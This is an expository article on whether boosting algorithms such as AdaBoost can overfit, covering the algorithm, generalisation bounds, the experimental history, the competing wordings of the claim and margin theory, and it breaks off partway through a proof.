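# Claims that boosting cannot overfit, and how statistics explained and qualified them

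## How boosting works and what "overfitting" can mean

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that build one accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) traces it to a theoretical question from 1988, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether one can turn any procedure that does slightly better than guessing into one that is almost always right. Robert Schapire soon proved that one can, and Yoav Freund then found a more efficient construction. In 1995 they introduced AdaBoost, which removed many of the practical difficulties of the earlier algorithms.

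On many datasets, AdaBoost's predictions for new cases kept improving long after it had fitted the training cases perfectly, when, under standard theory, further fitting should start to make them worse. People soon began to say that boosting does not overfit. In *CSC 665*, a set of university lecture notes, Zhang (2019) still calls AdaBoost "immune" to overfitting, though with quotation marks around the word. How true this is depends on what the algorithm does and on what "overfit" means, because the word has several meanings, and in practice a method can overfit in one sense but not in another.

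### Classification and weak learners

A classifier assigns a label to an example. In spam filtering, the example $x$ is an email, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for ordinary mail. The training set consists of $m$ labeled examples, and the usual assumption is that they are independent draws from one fixed, unknown population. Training error is the share of these $m$ examples that the classifier gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong on examples not used in the fitting, and it estimates the error on the whole population. A low training error is easy to achieve. A program that stores every training email with its label has zero training error, but it has no way to classify an email it hasn't stored.

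Schapire begins his lecture slides, *Boosting*, by observing that crude rules are easy to find ("if the message contains 'viagra', predict spam") but a single very accurate rule is hard to find. A weak learner is a procedure that takes weighted training examples and returns a crude rule, called a base classifier, whose weighted error is somewhat below one half. The edge, written $\gamma$, is one half minus this error. The base classifier may be a decision stump, which makes a single test on one attribute, or a larger decision tree built by a program such as C4.5.

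Requiring 55% accuracy from the weak learner is a stronger demand than it looks, because the learner has to reach it for every weighting of the examples that comes up, including weightings that put most of the weight on the hard cases.

### AdaBoost, round by round

Freund and Schapire (1997) gave the full account of the algorithm in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. With labels $-1$ and $+1$, a run of $T$ rounds goes as follows.

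1. Give every training example the same weight, $D_1(i) = 1/m$.
2. In round $t$, pass the examples with their weights $D_t$ to the weak learner, and get back a base classifier $h_t$.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. The sum is the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$.
4. Give $h_t$ a vote of $\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and the weight of each correctly classified one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$. Then divide all the weights by their sum, $Z_t$, so that they again add up to one.

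After the last round, the combined classifier predicts the sign of $F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t(x)$, which is a weighted majority vote of the base classifiers. A base classifier with an error of one half gets a weight $\alpha_t$ of zero, and the weight grows as the error shrinks. Freund's earlier algorithm required the size of the edge in advance. AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", measures the edge in each round and adapts to it.

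If ten examples each have weight 0.1 and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong, its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.42. The weight of each mistake rises to about 0.153, and that of each correct example falls to about 0.065. The weights now add up to about 0.917, and dividing by that sum gives a new weight of about 0.167 for each mistake and 0.071 for each correct example.

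The three mistakes together now carry exactly half of the total weight. Freund and Schapire point out that in every round, the update leaves the latest base classifier with an error of exactly one half on the new weights. That classifier would now do no better than guessing, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

Schapire continues an example with these numbers for two more rounds, with errors of 0.21 and 0.14 and votes of 0.65 and 0.92. These figures result when there are ten training examples, each base classifier gets three of them wrong, and no two classifiers share a mistake. Any two votes outweigh the third (even the two smallest, 0.42 and 0.65, add up to more than 0.92), so the combined classifier gets all ten examples right.

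### Why the training error falls so fast

Freund and Schapire proved that the training error of the combined classifier is at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2} \;\le\; \exp\Big(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\Big),$$

where $\gamma_t = \tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon_t$ is the edge in round $t$. Zhang gives a short proof. If the combined classifier is wrong on an example, then $yF(x)$ is zero or negative, so $\exp(-yF(x))$ is at least 1. The training error therefore cannot exceed the average of $\exp(-yF(x))$ over the training set, a quantity known as the exponential loss. Now follow the weight of a single example. Each round multiplies it by $\exp(-\alpha_t y h_t(x))$ and divides it by $Z_t$, so after $T$ rounds it equals $\exp(-yF(x))$ divided by $m$ and by the product of all the $Z_t$. Since the weights add up to one, the exponential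 loss must equal that product. Putting the formula for $\alpha_t$ into $Z_t = (1-\varepsilon_t)e^{-\alpha_t} + \varepsilon_t e^{\alpha_t}$ gives $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$, which is below 1 whenever the base classifier does better than guessing.

Suppose the weighted error is 0.3 in every round. Each factor is then $2\sqrt{0.21}$, about 0.9165. With 1,000 training examples, the training error is a multiple of 0.001, so it must be zero once the bound drops below 0.001, which happens at round 80. The exponential form on the right is slightly looser and gives 87. A million examples would need only 159 rounds, since the number grows with the logarithm of the sample size. A smaller edge requires far more rounds, about 1,375 for the same 1,000 examples if the weighted error is 0.45 in every round.

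Training error can fall faster than the bound guarantees. In the three-round example above, it reaches zero while the bound is still about 0.52. But assuming a constant error of 0.3 is optimistic, because Freund and Schapire expect the weak learner to do worse as the weights move further from their starting values.

### VC dimension and the price of many rounds

The theorem covers only examples the algorithm has already seen, and the email-storing program does just as well on those. To address new examples, Freund and Schapire used the theory of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Its central idea is that a good fit to the training data is stronger evidence of accuracy on new examples when the classifier comes from a restricted class, because a class that could fit any labels would have fitted these too.

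VC dimension measures how rich a class of classifiers is. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) defines it as the largest number $k$ for which members of the class can label some set of $k$ points in all $2^k$ ways. For example, suppose the classifiers in a class predict $+1$ on one side of a cut on a line and $-1$ on the other, and either side can be the positive one. They can label two points in all four ways, but they cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, because that would take two cuts, so the VC dimension is 2. For some classes, such as linear classifiers, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, though van Erven (2026) warns in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7* that this is not true of all classes. The number of examples a learner needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

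A weighted vote of $T$ base classifiers belongs to a much richer class than the base classifiers themselves. If the base class has VC dimension $d$, with $d$ at least 2, then Freund and Schapire showed that the class of votes has a VC dimension of at most

$$2(d+1)(T+1)\log_2\big(e(T+1)\big).$$

For the cuts on a line this limit is about 324 after ten rounds and about 68,500 after a thousand. Combined with Vapnik's general theorem, it yields the first generalisation bound for AdaBoost. With high probability over the draw of the training set,

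$$\text{error on the population} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Td}{m}}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors and the $O$ hides constants.

People took this as a warning against long runs. The training error may reach zero within a hundred rounds and can then fall no further, but the penalty keeps growing with the square root of the number of rounds. It becomes ten times as large between round 80 and round 8,000. One would therefore expect test error to fall at first and then climb, and Schapire draws such a curve under the heading "first guess". The resulting advice was to limit $T$. Freund and Schapire suggested stopping where the bound is lowest. Since that might stop the run much too early, they also suggested holding back some of the training data and choosing the $T$ with the fewest mistakes on it.

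The growing bound allows the test error to rise but does not imply that it will. The bound is also very loose. After ten rounds, with a VC dimension of 324, 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the penalty in Vapnik's theorem is about 0.82, which is more than the 0.5 error of random guessing. Since the bound already guarantees nothing at that point, its growth by a thousand rounds is weak evidence about the actual error. Schapire and colleagues nevertheless read the analysis as a prediction that test error will eventually rise. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, is more careful and concludes only that AdaBoost "could" overfit when $T$ is large. Experiments had begun to contradict the stronger reading by the time the 1997 paper appeared.

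### Three meanings of overfitting

By "overfitting", some people mean a train-test gap, where the classifier makes mistakes more often on fresh examples than on the training examples. Others mean rising test error, where the classifier gets worse on fresh examples as the rounds go by. Statisticians often mean excess error, where the method has fitted noise in the training labels and its error on the population therefore stays above the Bayes error, the lowest error that a classifier built from the true probabilities could achieve.

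The table compares one real run with two invented ones. Schapire and colleagues reported the real run, which used AdaBoost with C4.5 trees on a dataset of letters. The invented runs, Methods A and B, assume a population in which one label in ten is randomly flipped, so no classifier can have an error rate below 10%.

| Run | Final training error | Test error, early and late | Lowest possible error | Train-test gap | Rising test error | Excess error |
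|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost on letters, rounds 5 and 1,000 | 0% | 8.4%, then 3.1% | unknown | 3.1 points | no | 3.1 points at most |
| Method A (invented) | 0% | 16%, then 13% | 10% | 13 points | no | 3 points |
| Method B (invented) | 11% | 11%, then 12% | 10% | 1 point | yes | 2 points |

Method A has a very large gap between training and test error, yet every additional round lowered its test error. Method B has almost no gap, but its later rounds raised its test error. B is still the better choice of finished classifier because its final test error is lower. A user can use rising test error to decide when to stop boosting, but not to judge whether the resulting classifier is good.

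On the first meaning, the claim that boosting does not overfit is false almost by definition, because once the training error is zero, a single mistake on new data creates a gap between training and test error. The claim becomes interesting when it concerns rising test error, and harder to check when it concerns excess error, because the lowest possible error is known only in simulations. Excess error alone also doesn't show overfitting, since a rule that labels every email as ordinary mail may be far above the lowest possible error without having fitted any noise.

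*What is overfitting?* (2021), a conference abstract on the philosophy of machine learning, distinguishes two concepts of overfitting. The first covers both the train-test gap and the distance from the Bayes error. Under the second, a model overfits if a simpler one would generalise better. For boosting, this second concept amounts to rising test error, provided one measures complexity in rounds. On this account, a model that fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to do better.

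The abstract traces that expectation to an old dispute about whether a theory adjusted to fit known facts deserves less belief than one that predicted them. Drawing on the philosopher Colin Howson, it argues that in general the adjusted theory does not deserve less. On this view, simplicity is a stand-in for how well the evidence supports a model, and should decide only between models that are otherwise equal. That condition is hard to apply to AdaBoost. On the letter data, five trees and a thousand trees both fit the training set perfectly, but the thousand predict much better even though the five are simpler by any ordinary count.

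"Overfitting" can also refer to fitting the test set itself, which may happen when researchers try many models on the same test set. This is a different problem from overfitting the training data by running boosting for too many rounds. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for test-set overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions.

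### An objection to the bias-variance picture

The belief that complexity must hurt in the end usually leans on a formula. When the task is to predict a number and the penalty is the squared error, the expected error at a point $x$ splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(\mathbb{E}\hat f(x) - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the true average of $y$ at $x$, $\hat f$ is the fitted model, and the average runs over training sets and fresh labels. The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Textbooks add the interpretation that complex models have less bias, because they can fit more patterns, and more variance, because they change more when the data change, so the best model has intermediate complexity. This interpretation strongly shapes what people expect. Allister Bernard, whose letter opens *Thinking about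 statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* on a Columbia University statistics blog, was struck that larger neural networks generalise better, since the trade-off would lead one to assume the opposite.

In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025), Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts the bias-variance formula but rejects its interpretation as a tradeoff. He observes that the formula is an identity, true because the cross terms average to zero. It doesn't force one term up when another goes down, and bias and variance can both be zero. How they change depends on how one defines the models and their complexity. Recht calls the advice people take from the tradeoff picture "downright harmful" and offers boosting and large neural networks as counterexamples. In another post, he instead recommends collecting as much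 data as possible, setting some aside as a test set, finding many models that fit the rest exactly, and keeping the one with the lowest test error.

Recht is right about the algebra, and boosting is if anything a worse fit for the textbook picture, because the bias-variance identity applies to squared error and boosting is mostly judged by the number of wrong labels. Leo Breiman and others had to propose new definitions of bias and variance for classification. Using such definitions, Schapire and colleagues found cases in which boosting increased variance but still reduced error, so variance alone is a poor guide to the effect of more rounds.

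But the procedure does not show that long runs are safe. It needs its last step because some models predict badly even though they fit the training data perfectly. Recht admits that there is "a lot of magic" in the step that finds the models, and that is the step that needs explaining for boosting.

### Frequentist and Bayesian statements

The generalisation bound is a frequentist statement about how a procedure performs over repeated samples from a fixed, unknown population. At 95% confidence, it means that for any population, if one repeatedly drew training sets from it and ran AdaBoost for $T$ rounds on each, the error would stay within the bound for at least 95% of the draws. The 95% refers to these repeated draws, not to the probability that the one classifier a user has is good.

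A Bayesian statement concerns what to believe after seeing the data, given a prior distribution and a model. For example, given these 1,000 emails and this prior over how spam can differ from ordinary mail, the next message is spam with probability 0.8. Such a statement is about the case at hand, and it is only as trustworthy as the prior and the model. Freund and Schapire gave a partly Bayesian interpretation of AdaBoost. If the base classifiers make their mistakes independently of one another and of the true label, Bayes' rule gives each a weight of $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate. This matches AdaBoost's weight except for a factor of two that changes no prediction. A base classifier with an error rate of 0.3 that predicts spam would then multiply the odds of spam by 7/3. There is little reason to expect such independence in AdaBoost, since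 each round starts from the mistakes of the round before.

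## What was claimed, and on what evidence

The claim that boosting does not overfit began with experiments in which test error kept falling when theorists expected it to rise. Schapire and colleagues credit Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes with noticing this first, followed by Ross Quinlan and Leo Breiman. Drucker and Cortes (1995) ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a character-recognition task and presented the work at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, where Breiman asked Drucker questions.

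Most statisticians of the time began an analysis by assuming a probability model for the data and then estimated its parameters. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, guesses that 98% of them worked this way. He contrasts them with a community of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, "plus a few aging statisticians", that formed in the mid-1980s around neural networks and decision trees. They worked on problems such as speech and handwriting recognition, treated the source of the data as a black box, and judged a method by its accuracy on test data. They considered a test-error curve that kept falling to be a result even if nobody could explain it.

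### Running past zero training error

In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, Freund and Schapire (1996) tried AdaBoost on 27 benchmark problems from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. Their bound on the training error was often loose but qualitatively right. But the test error tended to be much lower than their theory suggested, which they called "a clear defect in our theoretical understanding".

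In the same year Quinlan, in *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5*, tested Freund and Schapire's suggestion that where boosting did badly, the cause was too many rounds, which make the combined classifier too complex. If so, it should help to stop as soon as the combined classifier gets every training example right. With C4.5, Quinlan's own tree program, this often took only three rounds. He compared this rule with runs of ten rounds on 27 data sets. Stopping early lowered accuracy on 17 of them, raised it on six and made no difference on four. Quinlan concluded that "much of the benefit realized by boosting seems to be caused by overfitting", by which he meant adding trees when there was nothing left to correct on the training set.

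In *Arcing Classifiers*, Breiman (1998) ran much the same comparison with longer runs and a different tree program, CART. He used "arcing" for methods that adaptively resample the training data and combine the results, and AdaBoost was the main one he studied. On nine data sets, he recorded the test error at the first round with zero training error and again after 50 rounds. The table shows six of these data sets, with the error of a single CART tree for comparison.

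| Data set | Rounds to zero training error | Test error on stopping there | Test error after 50 rounds | Test error of one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 5 | 7.9% | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Satellite | 5 | 12.6% | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| DNA | 5 | 6.4% | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Heart | 3.0 | 5.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% |
| Glass | 4.9 | 28.1% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diabetes | 5.0 | 28.6% | 26.6% | 25.3% |

Continuing to boost after the training error reached zero lowered the test error on all nine data sets. On the 5,000 test letters, the error fell from 7.9% to 3.4%, or from 395 mistakes to 170, which is far too large a drop to be chance. On the DNA and heart data, boosting would have been slightly worse than a single tree if Breiman had stopped at zero training error, so the whole gain over a single tree came from rounds that the theory gave no reason to run.

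In the best-known version of the experiment, Schapire and colleagues boosted C4.5 trees on the letter data for 1,000 rounds. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. Bagging, Breiman's method of training each tree on a random resample of the data and giving every tree an equal vote, reduced this to 6.6% with 1,000 trees. Boosting fitted every training example by round 5 and ended with a test error of 3.1%. By then the combined classifier had more than two million tree nodes, or over a hundred for each example in the data set. Schapire and colleagues also plotted how the training examples' margins changed over the run, and based their explanation on those plots.

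Breiman also used simulated data, for which he could calculate the lowest possible error, to see how close boosting comes to it. He drew training sets of 300 cases and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. On the "waveform" problem, where the lowest possible error is 13.2%, boosting had a test error of 17.8% after 50 trees, 16.6% after 250 and 16.8% after 500. On "twonorm", where the lowest possible error is 2.3%, its test error fell from 4.9% to 3.7% over the same range. Breiman describes these rates as close to the minimum, which is generous for waveform, where boosting still made about a quarter more mistakes than the best possible classifier. The small rise on waveform between 250 and 500 trees is within the sampling error, so the extra trees did no visible harm, but they did not remove the excess error either. Some of that excess would be expected with any method trained on only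 300 cases.

### Data sets on which boosting did worse

The same early papers also report failures. In Quinlan's main experiment, boosting did better than a single C4.5 tree on 21 data sets and worse on six, and his abstract mentions "severe degradation on some datasets". Boosting did the most harm on the colic and iris data. On colic, the error rose quickly as he added rounds, so rising test error had been reported by 1996.

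Quinlan doubted that complexity was the cause, because the damage could appear after very few rounds. He noticed that the weights sometimes shifted heavily towards some classes. The three species in the iris data start with equal weight, but by the fifth round their weights had become very unequal, and a tree grown on such weights can still get a large vote. He then let each tree's vote vary with its confidence about the case being classified. This improved the results on 25 of the 27 data sets and worsened them on one, although he admitted that the change was ad hoc and weakened the link to the theory. If Quinlan was right, part of what people called overfitting in boosting was a fault in how the trees voted.

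Breiman's diabetes results don't fully support either side. Continuing from zero training error to 50 rounds of boosting lowered the test error from 28.6% to 26.6%, as defenders of boosting would expect. But the test error was 25.3% for a single tree, 23.9% for bagging, and 23.6% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates the classes with a flat boundary. A user who checked only whether the test error was still falling would have missed that it was better not to boost at all.

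Breiman counted 39 data sets in the combined results of Quinlan and of Freund and Schapire. On five of them, the error of boosting was more than 20% higher than that of a single C4.5 tree, which never happened with bagging. He conjectured that outliers were the cause, because a case that the trees keep getting wrong gains weight until it appears many times in the resampled training sets, and in a small data set this may be enough to distort the trees.

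Others soon reported similar problems. Maclin and Opitz (1997), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Bagging and Boosting*, found that boosting usually produced better ensembles than bagging, but they described bagging as "relatively impervious to overfitting" and boosting as "more susceptible". In a larger study of 23 data sets, Opitz and Maclin (1999) again found cases where boosting did worse than a single classifier, and suspected that noise was the cause. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, found that bagging did much better than boosting when the labels contained substantial noise.

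### The wording of the claim

Most of the people who ran these experiments worded their claims carefully. The two best-known statements date from 2000, and Mease and Wyner (2008) quote them in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*. Both come from published comments, one by Breiman and one by Freund and Schapire, on a paper in which the statisticians Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani explained AdaBoost as a way of fitting a statistical model. The commentators objected that this explanation left out the most interesting fact about the algorithm, its resistance to overfitting. Breiman stated this more strongly than Freund and Schapire did.

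Later summaries were less precise. An online data-mining guide by Togaware says that people first thought AdaBoost does not overfit, and that it generally doesn't, although others have since shown that it can. The table lists the wordings of the claim from strongest to weakest.

| Wording | Who wrote it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "immune" to overfitting | Zhang, 2019, with the quotation marks | nothing, if taken literally |
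| "almost never overfits the data no matter how many iterations it is run" | Breiman, 2000, quoted by Mease and Wyner | rare exceptions, but no limit on rounds |
| "generally does not, even for large numbers of iterations" | Togaware | exceptions, and very long runs |
| test error "usually does not increase as its size becomes very large" | Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | exceptions, and every other sense of overfitting |
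| "relative (but not complete) immunity to overfitting" | Freund and Schapire, 2000, quoted by Mease and Wyner | overfitting, only less of it than one would expect |

In these papers, Breiman, Quinlan, and Freund and Schapire never wrote that boosting cannot overfit. Mease and Wyner mention "claims that boosting never overfits" without naming anyone who made them. Zhang comes closest with the word "immune", which is in quotation marks in the original. In the paper with the letter experiment, Schapire and colleagues warn that a vote of many classifiers can be much more complex than its members and can therefore overfit. The absolute claim looks like shorthand for these researchers' findings, and critics then argued against it.

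Schapire and colleagues' wording is the most useful because it refers only to a rise in test error, the quantity they measured. "Immunity" could refer to any of the three meanings of overfitting.

The differences also affect what counts as a refutation. One clear example of rising test error, such as Quinlan's colic data, is enough to disprove "never", but disproving "almost never" requires a rate of failure over many typical problems. In his slides for a talk, *Boosting: more than an ensemble method for prediction*, Anestis Antoniadis lists Breiman's sentence among the common answers of five years earlier and marks it "not true", without giving such a rate. Breiman's own count of five data sets in 39 doesn't settle the question either, because it compares boosting with a single tree, whereas his sentence is about what happens as more rounds are run.

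By 2007 some statisticians were making the opposite generalisation. Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn wrote that AdaBoost and other boosting algorithms are clearly "overfitting eventually", and that early stopping is necessary. Buja, Mease and Wyner (2007), in *Comment*, contrasted this with Breiman's sentence and asked what had changed in the seven years between them. They knew of no theory showing that overfitting must happen in all the cases Breiman had in mind, and said that examples of it were rare, especially when the base classifiers were large trees. They also thought some of the published examples were artificial.

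### Why the strong version spread

Much of the claim's appeal came from contradicting the prediction that test error would rise. Without that prediction, a curve that flattened out at round 300 would have attracted little notice. Breiman argued in *Arcing Classifiers* that if the bound based on VC dimension were tight, the first combined classifier with zero training error should also have the lowest test error, because it is the simplest one that fits. It never did in his experiments. This is a good reason to reject the prediction, but people could easily take it to show that boosting is safe from overfitting.

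The benchmarks that made boosting famous also contained little noise. On the shuttle data, Breiman's boosted trees had a test error of 0.007%, or one mistake in 14,500 cases, so hardly any of the labels can have been wrong or random. The letter data can't have been very noisy either if a classifier gets 97% of the test letters right. On the diabetes data, every method Breiman tried had an error of 23% or more, which suggests that the classes overlap heavily, and boosting did worse than a single tree. But a high error rate alone doesn't predict that boosting will fail. On the glass data, boosting still had an error of 22%, compared with 30.4% for a single tree.

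Boosting theory had led people to think in terms of noiseless problems. Boosting was originally supposed to achieve arbitrarily high accuracy, which is possible only if the lowest possible error is zero. Breiman pointed out that when the classes overlap at all, no procedure meets the formal definition of a weak learner, so the theorem that guarantees high accuracy on new cases does not apply to most real data. The bound on training error still holds, because it depends only on the weighted errors that a run actually produces.

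Every run was also finite. Quinlan used ten rounds in his main comparison, Breiman mostly 50, and Schapire and colleagues 1,000. Breiman's phrase "no matter how many iterations" goes beyond all of these, and no finite run could confirm it. Mease and Wyner describe a rival view, that boosting nearly always overfits eventually, but very slowly, and they cite a 1998 paper by Grove and Schuurmans with examples from very long runs. They note that experiments can hardly refute this view, because its defenders can always ask for more rounds. The experiments are still informative for someone choosing between 100 rounds and 1,000.

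The last circumstance is that people judged classifiers by counting wrong labels, which hides a good deal of overfitting. Suppose that 60% of the emails of a certain kind are spam. The best classifier labels them all as spam and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that gives each of these emails a 99% probability of being spam makes the same number of mistakes, though its probability is badly off. Buja and colleagues report that in practice, when AdaBoost classifies well, the class probabilities derived from it are often "extremely overfitted", with values near zero and one. If people had scored probabilities in the same experiments, boosting could have gained a different reputation.

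In a comment printed with Breiman's 2001 paper, the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron gave a more general reason to be wary. His first rule was that "New methods always look better than old ones." He thought that honest comparisons were very difficult to run, and that researchers may cheat without meaning to by picking examples that suit the new method or by putting less effort into tuning the old one. His second rule was that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones.

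Efron was not writing about the boosting experiments in particular, and his first rule applies to them less than to most. Quinlan, who wrote C4.5, and Breiman, who invented bagging, both reported that boosting usually beat their own methods. They left their tree programs at the default settings, so a carefully tuned single tree might have narrowed the gap. The choice of examples is a more serious worry. Quinlan singled out the letter data, his largest data set, as a case of dramatic improvement, and it became the standard illustration. In the same paper he plotted the error rising on the colic data, but few later accounts of boosting start with that example.

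### The algorithm first, the explanation later

Efron's comment also describes how statisticians usually respond to a method like this. In his view, new algorithms come from people with new problems, often outside statistics, and one of the best things statisticians do is "clarify the inferential basis" of a method after it has appeared. He meant working out what the method estimates and under which assumptions it can be trusted. His recent example was the analysis of boosting by Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani. In 2005 he again described statisticians as explaining imported ideas "in terms of basic inferential theory". He and Hastie later made this sequence, with the algorithm first and the inferential argument for it second, a theme of their textbook *Computer Age Statistical Inference* (2016).

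Boosting fits this account, but the explanation came in stages and did not at first cover the finding that had made the algorithm famous, that test error kept falling after training error had reached zero. In 1998 Breiman thought that AdaBoost worked mainly by reducing variance, as bagging does. A year later, according to Buja and colleagues, he had learned of cases in which it mainly reduced bias, and he wrote that the laboratory results were excellent "but the theory is in disarray". By then Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani had circulated their analysis, which showed statisticians what AdaBoost estimates but did not explain the continued fall in test error. In 2001 Breiman still wrote that no theory for finite samples explained why boosting works so well.

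Some of the new algorithms have more adjustable parameters than data points. Efron guessed that, unless the trade-off between bias and variance had been suspended for them, their success must depend on some form of bias "lurking somewhere inside the theory". AdaBoost has no obvious source of such bias, since no step of the algorithm limits the size of the final vote or penalises its complexity. Freund, Schapire and their colleagues had already proposed a measure of that complexity that does not depend on the number of rounds.

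## Margins: why more rounds need not mean more complexity

The penalty in Freund and Schapire's bound grows with the number of rounds because each round adds a base classifier to the vote. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues replaced the number of rounds in this penalty with a measure of how decisive the vote is on the training examples. They reasoned that a decisive vote of a thousand classifiers gives nearly the same predictions as some much smaller vote, so the complexity that matters is the smaller vote's.

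### The margin of an example

Divide each of AdaBoost's votes by their total, so that the shares $a_t = \alpha_t / \sum_s \alpha_s$ add up to one, and write $f(x) = \sum_t a_t h_t(x)$. The margin of an example $(x, y)$ is the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the wrong one:

$$y f(x) \;=\; \sum_{t:\,h_t(x) = y} a_t \;-\; \sum_{t:\,h_t(x)\neq y} a_t .$$

It lies between $-1$ and $1$, and it is positive when the combined classifier is right.

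Suppose five base classifiers have votes of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 2, so their shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The table gives the margins of four spam emails.

| Email | Classifiers that predict spam | Share for spam | Share against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all five | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1, 3 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
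| D | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The combined classifier gets email D wrong although three of the five base classifiers get it right, because the other two have more combined weight. It gets A, B and C right, and these three count the same in the training error. But moving slightly more than 0.05 of the weight from the base classifiers that get C right to those that get it wrong would reverse the result for C, while reversing the result for A would require moving more than half of the weight.

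Larger votes alone do not increase the margin. Multiplying all five votes by ten multiplies $F(x)$ by ten but leaves every margin unchanged.

With more than two classes, the margin is the right label's share of the vote minus the largest share for any wrong label. If the right label, "Q", gets 0.4 of the vote and three other letters get 0.2 each, the margin is 0.2, even though most of the vote went to wrong labels.

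### Margins in the letter experiment

The letter data has 26 classes, 16,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. Figures in course slides from Princeton University show that the training error stayed at zero after round 5, but the margins changed a great deal.

| | Round 5 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training examples with a margin of 0.5 or less | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
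| Smallest margin | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Test error | 8.4% | 3.3% | 3.1% |

At round 5, about 1,230 training letters had a margin of 0.5 or less, and by round 100 none did. Over the same rounds, mistakes on the test letters fell from 336 to 132. In the next 900 rounds, the smallest margin rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, and test mistakes fell only to 124, a drop that could easily be chance.

The reason is that AdaBoost weights each example in proportion to $\exp(-yF(x))$. The examples with the smallest margins therefore keep the largest weights even when the combined classifier gets every example right, and the weak learner has to concentrate on them. Schapire and colleagues found that AdaBoost raised these small margins while lowering large ones. With C4.5 trees, the largest margins in the final vote stayed well below 1, whereas after 1,000 rounds of bagging as many as half of the examples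 could have a margin of exactly 1. But bagging also left many more examples with margins near zero, and its test error was higher.

This is only a correlation. Margins and test accuracy could both improve with more rounds without either affecting the other, but the theorem gives a reason to think they are connected.

### The theorem

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the class from which the weak learner takes its base classifiers, and suppose for now that it is finite, with $|\mathcal{H}|$ members. Schapire and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every weighted vote $f$ of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies, for every threshold $\theta > 0$,

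$$\Pr_{\text{population}}\big[y f(x) \le 0\big] \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{training}}\big[y f(x) \le \theta\big] \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|\;\ln m}{m\,\theta^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\,\right).$$

The left side is the error on the population. The right side is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\theta$, plus a penalty for the size of the base class. The first term replaces the training error in the older bound, and the penalty grows as $\theta$ shrinks.

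The theorem holds for every vote and every threshold at once, so one can run AdaBoost first, look at the margins, and then pick the threshold that gives the best bound. The theorem also applies to bagging and to any other way of choosing the weights.

On the letter data, the share of training examples with margins of 0.5 or less fell from 7.7% at round 5 to zero at round 100. The penalty term in the bound is the same at both rounds, so the bound fell by 7.7 percentage points. The test error fell by 5.1 points.

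### The proof

The proof compares the vote $f$ with a small random sample of its members. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) give a compact modern account of it in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*.

Start by treating the shares $a_t$ as probabilities, and draw $N$ base classifiers independently from the vote, allowing repeats. Call their plain average $g$. With the five classifiers above, each draw picks classifier 1 with probability 0.30, classifier 2 with probability 0.25, and so on. A single draw is therefore right about email B with probability 0.65, and the expected margin of B under $g$ is $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, exactly its margin under the full vote. The same holds for any example, so $g$ is an unbiased estimate of $f$. (PAC-Bayes theory later gave this random draw a partly Bayesian reading.)

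The next step shows that $g$ is usually close to $f$. For a given example, $g(x)$ is an average of $N$ independent values of $+1$ or $-1$. By a standard inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding, such an average misses its expected value by more than $\theta/2$ in a given direction with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. This rules out two kinds of disagreement, apart from rare draws:

- If $f$ gets an example wrong, the margin under $f$ is at most zero, so the margin under $g$ is unlikely to be above $\theta/2$.
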